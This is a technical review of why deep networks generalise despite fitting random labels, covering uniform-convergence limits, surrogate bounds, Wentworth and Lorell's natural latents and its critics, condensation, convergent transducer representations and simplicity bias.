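Explicit regularisation did little to stop the networks from fitting random labels. With two regularisation techniques in use, the ImageNet network still fitted 91 per cent of its random labels, although AlexNet with a penalty on large weights failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues also tried randomising only some of the labels. The CIFAR-10 networks fitted the training set perfectly however many labels were randomised, but their test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels, towards the 90 per cent expected from random guessing.

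The architecture and training method do not select from the same small class of functions whatever the data. If they did, the guarantee for small classes would keep training error close to true error on every source, including one that attaches random labels to photographs. Every function has a true error of 90 per cent on that source, but the training error in the experiments was zero.

Counting leads to the same conclusion. There are 10^50,000 ways to sort 50,000 photographs into ten categories. If training can fit even half of them, the class contains at least half that many functions. The logarithm of its size is then about 115,000, so the finite-class bound on the gap exceeds 1. This rules out a small class, whether it is fixed by the architecture alone or by the architecture and training method together.

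### Letting the class depend on the data

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, conclude from these experiments that deep networks do not have a simple class, "even in the effective sense". That follows if the effective class must be the same for all data. But they also acknowledge that the classical guarantee covers the worst possible source, so a complex class may still work well on a limited set of sources that suit it.

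We can therefore restate the premise for one source at a time. For a given source of natural data, there is a small class *G*, fixed before sampling, that contains the trained network with probability at least 1 − η. If δ is the chance of an unrepresentative sample, the network's gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ − η.

Random labels amount to a different data source. The experiment shows that the class for that source is enormous, but it does not show how large the class is for true labels. In this data-conditional form, the hypothesis is about networks together with natural data, so random labels do not refute it.

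Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, prove a theorem in which the data plays this kind of role. They consider networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights, and define *W* as the number of hidden units such a network needs to classify everything from a given source correctly by a fixed margin. With the other quantities fixed, a number of examples proportional to *W*² is enough for good accuracy, provided the trained network is wide enough and has its lowest possible training loss. Making the network even wider does no harm. They also show that, for some sources, a sample smaller than a constant multiple of *W* leads to poor generalisation.

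The theorem requires a minimum distance between inputs with different labels. If a coin toss decides each label, the same photograph can get either label, so this condition fails and the theorem gives no guarantee. The amount of data needed depends on how complicated the source is, as the data-conditional form requires. But *W* counts hidden units, not concepts, and for deeper networks Yu and colleagues show only that suitable thresholds exist.

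### How small can the class be?

The gaps that Zhang and colleagues measured on true labels imply a minimum size for the class. The small Inception network had a gap of about 14 percentage points on CIFAR-10. For the finite-class formula to allow a gap that large at 95 per cent confidence, the logarithm of the class size must be at least about 2,000. The class of all functions that use ten yes-or-no concepts from a stock of a million to choose among ten answers has a log size of about 2,500, so a class of that kind is still possible.

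On ImageNet, the unregularised network had a gap of about 40 points, for which the same calculation gives a floor of about 400,000. Functions of ten concepts with 1,000 possible answers reach only about 7,200. The network must therefore have used many more concepts, combined them in more complicated ways, or learned something else as well.

Mistakes in the labels cause a related problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if a fraction *q* of labels is unpredictable, even the best possible function has a true error of *q*. A network that fits every training label has zero training error, so its gap is at least *q* however much data it receives. The experiments with partly random labels suggest that networks memorise such mistakes. So even on natural data, a small class can't contain the whole function if the labels are noisy and training continues until the network fits them all.

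The restatement also needs a definition of "natural data". If the term just meant data on which networks generalise, the hypothesis would be true by definition. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss two reasons why simple functions might suit real data. The world may be simple, though they doubt that this general claim explains much. Alternatively, the simplicity may come partly from people, who decide what to record and how to classify it. For example, people sorted the photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten categories, which could partly explain why a network succeeds on them. They add that this explanation is weaker for internet text, which people do much less to prepare. Only simplicity that comes from the world would support the natural abstraction hypothesis.

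Networks trained on random labels still learn something about the structure of their inputs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels and then on fresh photographs. The earlier training sometimes helped, because the networks had learned properties of the images, and sometimes hurt, because their later layers had become too specialised. A network can therefore have useful features and still memorise its labels. A small generalisation gap also requires a limit on how the network combines its features, and a network that fits random labels exceeds any such limit.

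### A learner that generalises without uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, asked whether uniform convergence can always explain generalisation if the class is tailored to the source and the training method. They considered the most favourable classes possible, each formed by discarding an unlikely fraction δ of the samples the source might supply and keeping only the functions the learner produces from the rest. Any class that contains the trained function with high probability must include one of these, so if uniform convergence fails for all of them, no other choice of class can help.

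Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and *D* noise coordinates, where *D* is much larger than the number of examples *n*. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is 2*y***u**, where **u** is a fixed vector of length 1/√*n*, so the signal alone determines the label. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/*D*, so the noise vector has a squared length of about 32.

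The learner starts with all weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent, which sets the weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal weights become 2*n***u**, and the noise weights become the sum of the noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. The classifier is right when its output multiplied by the correct label is positive.

- On a new input, the signal contributes 2*n***u** · 2**u** = 4. The contribution of the noise averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 32√(*n*/*D*), or 0.32 if *D* is 10,000 times *n*. The total is almost certainly positive.
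- On a training example, the signal again contributes 4. The noise weights include this example's own noise vector, which contributes about 32. The total is about 36.
- On a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, the signal contributes 4 and the noise about −32. The total is about −28, so the classifier is wrong.

The classifier is therefore right about nearly all new inputs but wrong about every example in the reversed version of its training sample. The reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original because a Gaussian distribution centred on zero is symmetric.

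Uniform convergence requires a collection of samples, with total probability at least 1 − δ, such that any function learned from one sample in the collection has an error close to its true error on every sample in the collection. A random sample falls outside the collection with probability at most δ, and so does its reversed version. If δ is at most a quarter, both fall inside at least half the time. With enough noise coordinates, the function learned from a sample nearly always has a true error near zero but misclassifies every point in the reversed version. The collection must therefore contain a pair of samples for which this happens, and for that pair the gap between the function's true error and its error on the reversed sample is close to 1.

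All the functions in this class have the same signal weights, and any two of them agree on nearly every new input, yet the class is too rich for uniform convergence. Agreement between networks trained on different samples is therefore weaker evidence for a small class than it might seem, because the networks may still differ on rare inputs in ways that depend on their samples. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the difficulty also affects bounds that vary from function to function, so replacing the class with a soft preference doesn't remove it.

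The example is consistent with the central theorem of learning theory, which links uniform convergence to learning from every possible source. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that a particular algorithm can still succeed on a particular source without uniform convergence.

### Does this happen in real networks?

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network trained in the usual way. It had to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.1. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 units, and they trained it on about 4,000 to 65,000 points. Its test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training points. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every point in this new sample, even though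 the sample was just as likely to be drawn as the original.

They also measured how existing bounds change with the amount of data, using a five-layer network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With *n* training examples, the test error fell as *n*^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as *n*^0.68. Ten times as much data would therefore cut the test error to about 37 per cent of its previous value but multiply the bounds by at least 4.8. The bounds depend partly on how far the weights move during training, and that distance grew with the amount of data. These results are for training on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Unlike the linear example, the measurements cover only particular published bounds, so they do not show that every possible bound for the digit network must fail.

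Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), notes that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation. The proof also depends on the error on the reversed sample being higher than the true error in the linear example, whereas someone using a classifier worries that its true error is higher than its training error. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) repeats an earlier observation that no such result is possible for one-sided bounds, which only cover cases where the training error is lower than the true error.

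Every function in the minimal class has a low true error, so its true error cannot exceed its training error by much. But this explains very little, because one must already know that all the functions have low true error. The same 2026 paper proves a conjecture from earlier work about a failure of one-sided uniform convergence, so the one-sided version is not a general remedy.

### Replacing the network with a simpler surrogate

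Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, propose comparing the trained function *f* with a surrogate *s*, a simpler function that behaves similarly. The gap of *f* then splits into three parts:

*R*(*f*) − *E*(*f*) = [*R*(*f*) − *R*(*s*)] + [*R*(*s*) − *E*(*s*)] + [*E*(*s*) − *E*(*f*)].

This holds for any *s*, because the added terms cancel. Uniform convergence only has to control the middle bracket, which is the surrogate's own gap. Negrea and colleagues allow the surrogate to fall outside its small class with some probability, just as the data-conditional form allows the network to fall outside its class.

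In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the obvious surrogate keeps the signal weights and sets the noise weights to zero. It has few parameters and makes no errors on the training sample or on new inputs. The original classifier gives a different answer only when the noise outweighs the signal, which almost never happens on a new input. Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered this surrogate, and objected that a bound for it would not fully explain why the original generalises. Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence provides only part of the explanation. The rest requires a separate argument that the two classifiers agree, which here is the calculation of how little the noise contributes.

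They also construct a learner for strings of bits that is wrong only when a new string is a training string with every bit flipped. With 1,000 training strings of 40 bits each, it is wrong on fewer than one string in a billion. But it is wrong on nearly every string in the sample made by flipping every bit of the training strings, so uniform convergence fails. Their surrogate discards bits from the start of each training string and averages over random replacements. If it discards 20 of the 40 bits, their theorem limits the original learner's expected gap to about 0.7 percentage points.

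If the surrogate keeps no information about the sample, it is the same for every sample. Its class then has one member and uniform convergence is automatic, but the decomposition only restates the gap that needs explaining. A surrogate that keeps all of the information is the original function. Negrea and colleagues warn that both choices lead to tautologies.

Another of their examples is a linear model with more features than data points, which fits every noisy label exactly. The surrogate is the model the same method would have produced from the same inputs without the noise. Under certain conditions on the features, uniform convergence holds for the surrogate, and fitting the noise adds very little to the original model's error on new data. The unavoidable gap from memorising noise appears in the last bracket, because the surrogate does not fit the noise and so has a higher training error.

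### Shared concepts plus idiosyncratic detail

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks resemble their linear classifier. On this view, one part of the network sets a simple boundary between the categories and dominates the network's answers on most inputs. Another part consists of meaningless patterns from the training sample, which distort the boundary where new inputs rarely fall. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Peter Bartlett and colleagues, in which the learned function is the sum of a simple component that predicts and a "spiky" one that fits the leftover noise.

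This gives the natural abstraction hypothesis a more plausible form. The simple part would be a function of shared concepts, and the rest would be detail specific to one network and its sample. Two networks could differ greatly in their detail and still use the same concepts. The small class would then contain the surrogates, not the networks. Let Δ be the probability that a network and its surrogate give different answers on a new input. With probability at least 1 − δ − η,

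*R*(*f*) ≤ *R*(*s*) + Δ ≤ *E*(*s*) + ε + Δ.

For example, suppose the surrogate gets 3 per cent of its training examples wrong, ε is 9 percentage points, and the two functions disagree on 2 per cent of new inputs. The network's true error is then at most 14 per cent.

The surrogates, like the networks, must come from a small class fixed before the sample is drawn. Networks trained on separate samples would therefore have to yield surrogates built from the same limited set of concepts, combined in a limited number of ways. The surrogate must also have a low training error on the real task for a small ε to give a useful bound.

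The disagreement Δ is easier to check than the size of the class, since it requires new inputs but no labels. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) turns this idea into computable bounds. It uses a surrogate simple enough to have its own tight guarantee, and unlabelled data to control the disagreement. It contrasts this with a 2025 method by Dziugaite and Roy, which prunes a network to find a smaller one inside it but works only for certain architectures.

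Neither method requires the surrogate to use concepts that other networks share. To connect the bound with natural abstractions, researchers would have to build the surrogate from concepts found in several independently trained networks and show that it still agrees with each of those networks on new data.

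## Theorems about which abstractions different minds must share

The argument about surrogates depends on separately trained networks sharing concepts. Experiments can test whether networks share concepts, but only a theorem could show that some kinds of learner must share them. Several theorems now show this for idealised learners, but they leave open how many concepts there are and whether training finds them.

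### Information that survives a chain

Wentworth's telephone theorem, from 2021, is named after the party game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. It applies to a sequence of messages in which each version depends only on the one before. The theorem shows that, in the long run, information about the original message either disappears or persists in a summary that no longer changes.

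For example, suppose the message consists of two random bits. Every player repeats the first bit correctly but gets the second wrong one time in ten. After ten players, the first bit is intact, but the second is right only about 55 per cent of the time, and the current version contains less than 0.01 bits of information about the original second bit.

The proof uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Each version depends on the original only through the previous version, so the information about *X*₀ can never rise. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off, and beyond some point further retellings lose almost none of it. The summary at step *t* is the list of probabilities a listener at that step should give to each possible original. It keeps everything *X*ₜ reveals about *X*₀, and it converges because late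 versions lead to nearly the same probabilities. In the example, it settles at certainty about the first bit and even odds on the second.

We can apply the theorem to a gear by drawing ever larger shells around a patch of its metal. The shells form a chain, because any information the patch carries about distant parts of the gear has to pass through every one. The gear's rotation speed is the kind of summary that gets through. The theorem doesn't limit how much information gets through. If every player in a game of telephone could repeat an encyclopaedia without error, the whole encyclopaedia would survive.

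The summary also depends on which shells one draws. Wentworth's next definition avoids this by using resampling, which needs only a list of variables and their joint distribution. The procedure starts with the actual values, replaces one of them with a random draw conditioned on all the others, and repeats this for one variable after another. The velocity of a single atom is soon lost, but the rotation speed of the gear persists because it can be inferred from the other patches each time. Information that survives must have been present in more than one place, and Wentworth calls it redundant. He also sketched an argument that every telephone summary is a function of this redundant information, because resampling one variable disturbs at most one shell and the later shells still determine the summary.

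Resampling works badly in finite systems, however. If every combination of values has a nonzero probability, enough resampling erases all information about the original values. The definition then picks out something useful only when the constraints between variables are exact or there are infinitely many variables.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replace the long chain with two observed variables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and two agents, Alice and Bob. Each agent has a probability model that explains the observations with its own latent variables. The two models make the same predictions about the observations, but, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out, such models can still have radically different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever latent variable he uses.

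The answer depends on two conditions. A latent variable Λ is a mediator if the observations are independent once we know its value:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ).

A latent variable mediates between observations if they are independent given its value, as a die's rolls are given its bias. A latent variable is redundant if each observation alone determines it. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any one patch shows the colour. A natural latent is a variable that is both redundant and a mediator.

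In practice, both conditions have to allow some error. Wentworth and Lorell measure the redundancy error by the conditional entropy H(Λ | *X*₁), the average number of bits of Λ that remain unknown once we know *X*₁. The mediation error is the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ still share once we know Λ.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A mediator can contain far too much information. For example, *X*₁ is itself a mediator, because once we know *X*₁, *X*₂ gives no further information about it. A redundant variable can contain far too little information. Even a constant is redundant, because we can know its value without observing *X*₁ or *X*₂.

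Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that every mediator determines every redundant variable. In the exact case the proof is short. Suppose that Λ is a mediator and *R* is redundant, so that *R* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). Fix the value of Λ. Now *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) must be independent too. But these are the same variable, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Fixing Λ therefore fixes *R*, which means that *R* is a function of Λ. When the conditions hold only approximately, Λ leaves at most

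ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of *R* unknown, where ε_med is the mediation error and ε_red is the redundancy error.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, since it determines all the others. Two natural latents for the same observations determine each other, so they differ only in how they label their values.

By the second theorem, if Alice's and Bob's latent variables are both mediators, Alice has her guarantee exactly when hers is natural. If it is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it by the first theorem. Conversely, suppose she has the guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, so Alice's must be a function of *X*₁. He could also use *X*₂, so hers must be a function of *X*₂ too. Her latent variable is therefore redundant, and since it is also a mediator, it is natural.

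The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's latent variable may contain a great deal that Alice's lacks. The converse relies on allowing Bob a very strange model, whose only "concept" is a complete record of half the data. Real learners have limited memory, so they may well share concepts that are not natural latents, though the theorem shows that this isn't guaranteed.

### Two batches of coin flips

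Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is the face that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches, because the flips are independent once we know it. The majority face is nearly redundant, because it is usually the same in both batches.

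Someone who sees only the second batch is left with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority face of the first. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows only the bias is left with an average of at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about that face.

A rough check gives an error of the same size. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. The majority face is in serious doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit. The bound of 0.12 can also be halved, because the first batch determines its own majority face exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero.

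The majority face is not a natural latent, because it isn't a mediator. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and a variable with two values can account for at most one bit. The bias mediates perfectly, but it isn't a natural latent either, because no finite batch determines an exact real number. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover, but the two batches still share information about the digits that rounding removed.

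*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses a different form of redundancy, in which each part has to give approximately the same information about the latent variable as all the parts together. This suits the bias better because nobody has to recover it exactly. Even so, a second batch adds about half a bit of information about the bias to what an equally long first batch gave. That is a small share of the information that two very long batches have in common, but the half bit does not shrink as the batches get longer.

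### When a natural latent exists

Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is temperature. In a closed container of gas at equilibrium, any chunk with many particles gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Because the particles move chaotically, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are roughly independent once we know the temperature, so temperature is also approximately a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell argue for this informally and do not calculate the errors.

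Which variables are natural depends on which parts of a system one compares. Suppose two gases push against each other through a movable piston that doesn't conduct heat. They settle at the same pressure but can have different temperatures. Two chunks of the same gas therefore share both temperature and pressure, while chunks on opposite sides of the piston share only pressure.

Many pairs of variables have no exact natural latent. One exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone, always with the same result, and the two variables are independent given that quantity. Suppose two random bits agree 90 per cent of the time. All four combinations can occur, so only a constant is exactly redundant, and a constant leaves the bits correlated. Using the first bit as the latent gives exact mediation but a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, nearly half of the information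 in the bit. In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, Wentworth and Lorell accept that exact redundancy is too restrictive to matter much in practice.

Approximate versions have been harder to prove. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell claimed in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that resampling a latent variable roughly preserves its redundancy. Within about two months, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed them that the claim was wrong. Lorell then published a new proof, covering both redundancy and mediation, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The new proof measures the errors differently, so it doesn't establish the original claim. The two theorems about mediators and translation don't rely on resampling, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

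### From agreement to a small class

The translation theorem can show what successful learners have in common, but it doesn't explain why they succeeded. These theorems don't imply that networks choose from a small set of functions, which would help explain generalisation. They assume that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions, including predictions about observations neither has seen. Two networks trained on different samples would meet this condition if both had learned the true distribution, but then they would already generalise, which is what we want to explain.

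The theorems also don't establish how many abstractions there are. Any particular pair of observations has at most one exact natural latent, apart from relabelling. But there are about 5 × 10^300 ways to divide 1,000 pixels into two groups, and each division could have a different natural latent. This number alone doesn't make the bound for finite classes useless, because the bound depends on the number's logarithm, which is only about 690.

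The bigger difficulty is that a natural latent can have any number of values. If *X*₂ is an exact copy of *X*₁, the natural latent is *X*₁ in full. Each observation determines it, and the two observations are independent once it is known. A network that used only this latent could still compute any function of its input.

The theorems also don't show that training finds natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect it. A system that has to predict some observations from others, with limited bandwidth at some step, has reason to keep only the smallest mediator. A system whose conclusions must not depend too heavily on any one input has reason to track information that many inputs share. Both reasons could apply to neural networks. But training doesn't always discard what is irrelevant, since Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier keeps all of its noise weights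 even though they don't help on new data.

### Criticisms and concessions

Chan, Lang and Jenner criticised Wentworth's mathematics in 2023, when it consisted mainly of the telephone theorem and the work on resampling. Wentworth agreed with much of their criticism, and the 2025 paper resolves only some of their objections.

Wentworth disagreed most about the choice of variables. Suppose we know that two particles are either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. If we describe them by their positions, the side is redundant, because we can work it out from either one. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and separation instead. The side then depends only on the centre of mass, and nothing is redundant.

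Wentworth replied that physics is local, which strongly favours dividing the world into patches of space and time. He argued that variables mixing the states of several distant patches make no sense, and that different descriptions of a single patch don't affect what is redundant across patches. Chan, Lang and Jenner still considered the centre of mass a reasonable variable, and pointed out that many overlapping local changes of description can add up to one that is not local. The 2025 paper does not resolve this dispute, because it assumes that the agents agree on some way to divide the observations.

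Everyday concepts raise the same difficulty. No single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" isn't redundant across atoms. It may be redundant across larger units, such as the animal's face, bark and genome, but a theory of concepts would have to explain why those are the right units without relying on the concept of a dog.

Another criticism was that the theorems describe infinite limits. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing beside it, but noise has wiped out any information about it by the time you reach another galaxy, so most useful abstractions apply at distances somewhere between the two. Wentworth agreed, and later said the finite case was harder than he had expected.

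Nate Soares, who had worked on similar ideas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same criticism in a separate review. After long discussions with Wentworth, he concluded that one of the resampling theorems held only for infinitely many variables. He also found an example in which the results for larger and larger finite systems do not approach the result for the infinite one. He could therefore learn nothing from the theorem about a concept such as "window", since the world contains only finitely many windows.

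The 2025 paper meets this objection. Its theorems apply to as few as two variables and bound the errors in bits. The bounds get worse as the number of variables grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large blocks.

Wentworth had also treated as nearly proven the claim that the information relevant far away has few dimensions. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that no theorem addressed the number of dimensions. Wentworth conceded that he had claimed too much. Examples from physics had led him to assume that exact constraints between distant parts would have few dimensions, and he now thought this might not be true in general. The 2025 paper doesn't fill this gap, as the example of the two copies shows.

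Wentworth generalised the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem from statistics. Roughly, his version shows that if a short summary of the data is enough to estimate the underlying parameters, most of the data must follow a particular simple family of distributions. Soares raised a related objection, that the theorem assumes short summaries exist, which is what he wanted explained. Wentworth accepted that this was a large gap. He had also hoped to use the theorem to show that redundant information leads to such distributions, but he told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof was wrong and that he thought the claim itself was 80 per cent likely to be false.

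Much the same objection applies to the 2025 paper. It shows what follows if a natural latent exists, and it gives a condition for existence in the exact case. But it doesn't show how often the world meets that condition.

Soares suspects that if the definition is loose enough to include windows, there will be a very large number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and aims will determine which ones it uses. If he is right, this weakens the case for convergence more than the case for generalisation, because the number of natural abstractions hardly affects the bound on the generalisation gap.

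Chan, Lang and Jenner also pointed out that information theory ignores the difficulty of computation. A message scrambled by a one-way function still contains all the information in the original, but recovering it is infeasible in practice. Similarly, Alice's latent variable could be a function of Bob's that is infeasible to compute. Wentworth entirely agreed and said he was working on the problem, but the 2025 theorems have the same limitation.

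Finally, they worried that Wentworth had announced a plan for empirical tests nearly two years earlier and had still produced no major experiment. He replied that he had run some fairly simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and that he runs experiments to inform himself, not to make a case to others. The 2025 paper contains no experiments of its own and relies on other people's evidence that networks develop similar representations.

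### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation starts from the problem of storing information so that it is easy to use, and it arrives at similar variables. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, contrasts this with Claude Shannon's information theory, which aims to encode everything as briefly as possible. In the shortest code, the answer to a simple question may be spread across the whole message. Condensation also saves space, but it sorts the information into separate pieces so that a typical question requires only a few of them. Demski's follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance*, calls this property local relevance.

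A small example shows the connection with natural latents. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be independent random bits, and let *X*₁ consist of *a* and *c*, and *X*₂ of *b* and *c*. People may ask about *X*₁, *X*₂ or both. The table gives the number of bits someone has to read to answer each question under three ways of storing the data.

| Records | Question about *X*₁ | Question about *X*₂ | Question about both |
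|---|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ and *X*₂ stored separately | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All three bits scrambled into one record | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* stored separately | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last arrangement is the best possible because the answers contain two, two and three bits. The record that both *X*₁ and *X*₂ require is *c*, which is also the natural latent between them.

The same holds for any arrangement that reaches the minimum for all three questions. The records needed for *X*₁ contain no more information than *X*₁ does, so *X*₁ determines all of them, including the shared record. By the same reasoning, *X*₂ also determines the shared record, which is therefore redundant. The records must also be independent of one another, because otherwise three bits of records would hold less than three bits of information. So *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given the shared record, which is therefore a mediator.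 Two learners who each found a perfect arrangement would thus have the same shared record, apart from relabelling.

Condensation thus derives agreement from efficiency. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent variable explains the connection between the observations, but they don't require it to be efficient. Condensation assumes that a learner aims to answer many different questions efficiently, which gives the learner a reason to isolate the shared variable.

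But like the theorems about natural latents, it starts from a given list of variables, and perfect arrangements are often impossible. The two bits that agree 90 per cent of the time have no perfect arrangement, because one would supply an exact natural latent, which they lack. In the examples Eisenstat works through, the best arrangement typically contains the latent variables one would want in a model of the problem. A network trained to make accurate predictions won't necessarily store information in this way.

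### Machines that behave almost alike

Two networks trained on different samples will rarely make exactly the same predictions. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asks whether systems that behave almost alike must still have similar internal structure. A transducer is a machine with hidden states. At each step it receives an action, produces an output and moves to a new state, possibly at random. Its outward behaviour is the probability of each sequence of outputs given each sequence of actions.

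Different machines can have the same behaviour. One of Cifuentes's examples outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on while the user chooses "continue", and keeps its place in the sequence when the user chooses "stay". A machine with two states can do this, and so can one with four. Merging the four states in pairs turns the larger machine into the smaller one without changing its behaviour. Cifuentes calls this kind of map a reduction. If every machine with a given behaviour reduces to the same smallest machine, then they all share that machine's structure.

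Earlier work had shown that unrestricted machines need not have a common smallest machine. Cifuentes shows that this remains true even when reductions may have errors. He measures a reduction's error as the difference between two probability distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one simple behaviour, the machines that produce it exactly have no common smallest machine, even if reductions may have any error below 1. If we include machines that produce this behaviour only approximately, no machine at all is a common target for reductions with errors below one half. Two systems can therefore behave identically without sharing structure in this sense, so any proof of convergence must restrict the machines in some way.

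One such restriction is that the machine must be predictive, meaning that its states contain no information about the future beyond what the history of actions and outputs already provides. For a given behaviour, the smallest predictive machine has one state for each group of histories that lead to the same predictions, and every predictive machine with that behaviour reduces to it.

However, very small changes in behaviour can destroy this agreement. Cifuentes constructs a series of behaviours whose difference from an original, 2^(−*n*), shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but their smallest predictive machines never reduce to the original's with an error below one half. This happens because two processes can be almost indistinguishable overall and still behave quite differently after an event that almost never happens.

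He restores the agreement by using a stricter measure, under which two behaviours are close only if their predictions are close after every possible history, however rare. Suppose a second behaviour is within ε of the original by this measure, and ε is less than half the smallest difference between the predictions of any two states in the original's smallest machine. Then every predictive machine with the second behaviour reduces to the original's smallest machine with an error of at most ε.

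Trained networks may well fail to meet this condition. A network can have a low average error on new data and still be wrong on rare cases, as Nagarajan and Kolter's examples showed.

Cifuentes gets a result under the ordinary measure for linear machines, in which the state is a vector and each step multiplies it by a matrix. The smallest linear machine is built from the Hankel matrix, a table with a row for every history and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of the row's history followed by the column's continuation. The rank of the table is the number of rows needed to build all the others as weighted sums, and it equals the number of dimensions of the smallest machine's state vector.

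A small change in behaviour alters each entry only slightly, so the rows of the two tables match to within a small error. If the original behaviour has finite rank and the new behaviour differs from it by a small enough ε, the smallest linear machine for the new behaviour reduces to the smallest one for the original with an error of at most 2Γε, where Γ depends only on the original behaviour. Larger machines also map to the smallest machine for the original under certain conditions, but Cifuentes gives no uniform bound on their error.

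Unlike Wentworth and Lorell's agents, these machines don't need a shared division of the observations into *X*₁ and *X*₂, although they must use the same list of actions and outputs. Networks could also have a small effective hypothesis class if natural processes had low rank and the networks learned the smallest machines for them. A linear machine of rank *d* with *s* possible pairs of action and output takes *s* · *d*² + 2*d* numbers to specify, so one with ten dimensions and four pairs needs only 420.

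Cifuentes assumes only that the rank is finite, so it could be enormous, and he doesn't show that training finds the smallest machine. He cites experiments that found predictive states in the internal activity of transformers, the type of network used in current language models, but knows of none that found linear machines. He suggests training networks on data from known linear machines and then looking for those machines inside the networks.

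## Other theories of why networks prefer a few functions

The theorems about shared abstractions do not show that training confines a network to a small class of functions. Four other lines of research offer possible explanations for why it might, based on how parameters determine functions, the structure of the data, the geometry of the training loss, and the short descriptions that many trained networks have. None of them assumes that different learners share concepts, so each is a possible alternative to the natural abstraction explanation, though some could be combined with it.

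### Random parameters and simple functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) found that networks whose parameters are all set at random compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. This tendency is known as simplicity bias.

The main test by Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones. The network can express almost all of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No program can compute this length for every string, so they estimated it from how much a standard compression method shortens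 the string. The method shortens the string for "always no" to almost nothing but hardly shortens a string of coin tosses.

If *K*(*f*) is the estimated complexity of a function *f*, the probability that random parameters produce it satisfies

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, for example, a function of complexity 20 could have a probability of up to one in a million, but a function of complexity 100 could have at most about one in 10^30.

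The reasoning behind the bound is that common functions are easy to describe. Suppose we list the functions in order of how often random parameters produce them. Anyone who knows the architecture can reconstruct this list, and can then pick out a function of probability *P* with a code of about log₂(1/*P*) bits. So if the architecture has a short description, only functions with short descriptions can be common.

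This doesn't establish that simple functions are common. Louis (2025) points out in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* that the bound would still hold if all functions were equally likely. The evidence for the bias comes from Valle Pérez and colleagues, who sampled up to ten billion parameter settings. The functions' frequencies varied as widely as a sample of that size could show, and all the frequent functions had low complexity. A curve fitted to the frequencies implies a range of 39 orders of magnitude across all 2^128 functions, but most of that range is extrapolated.

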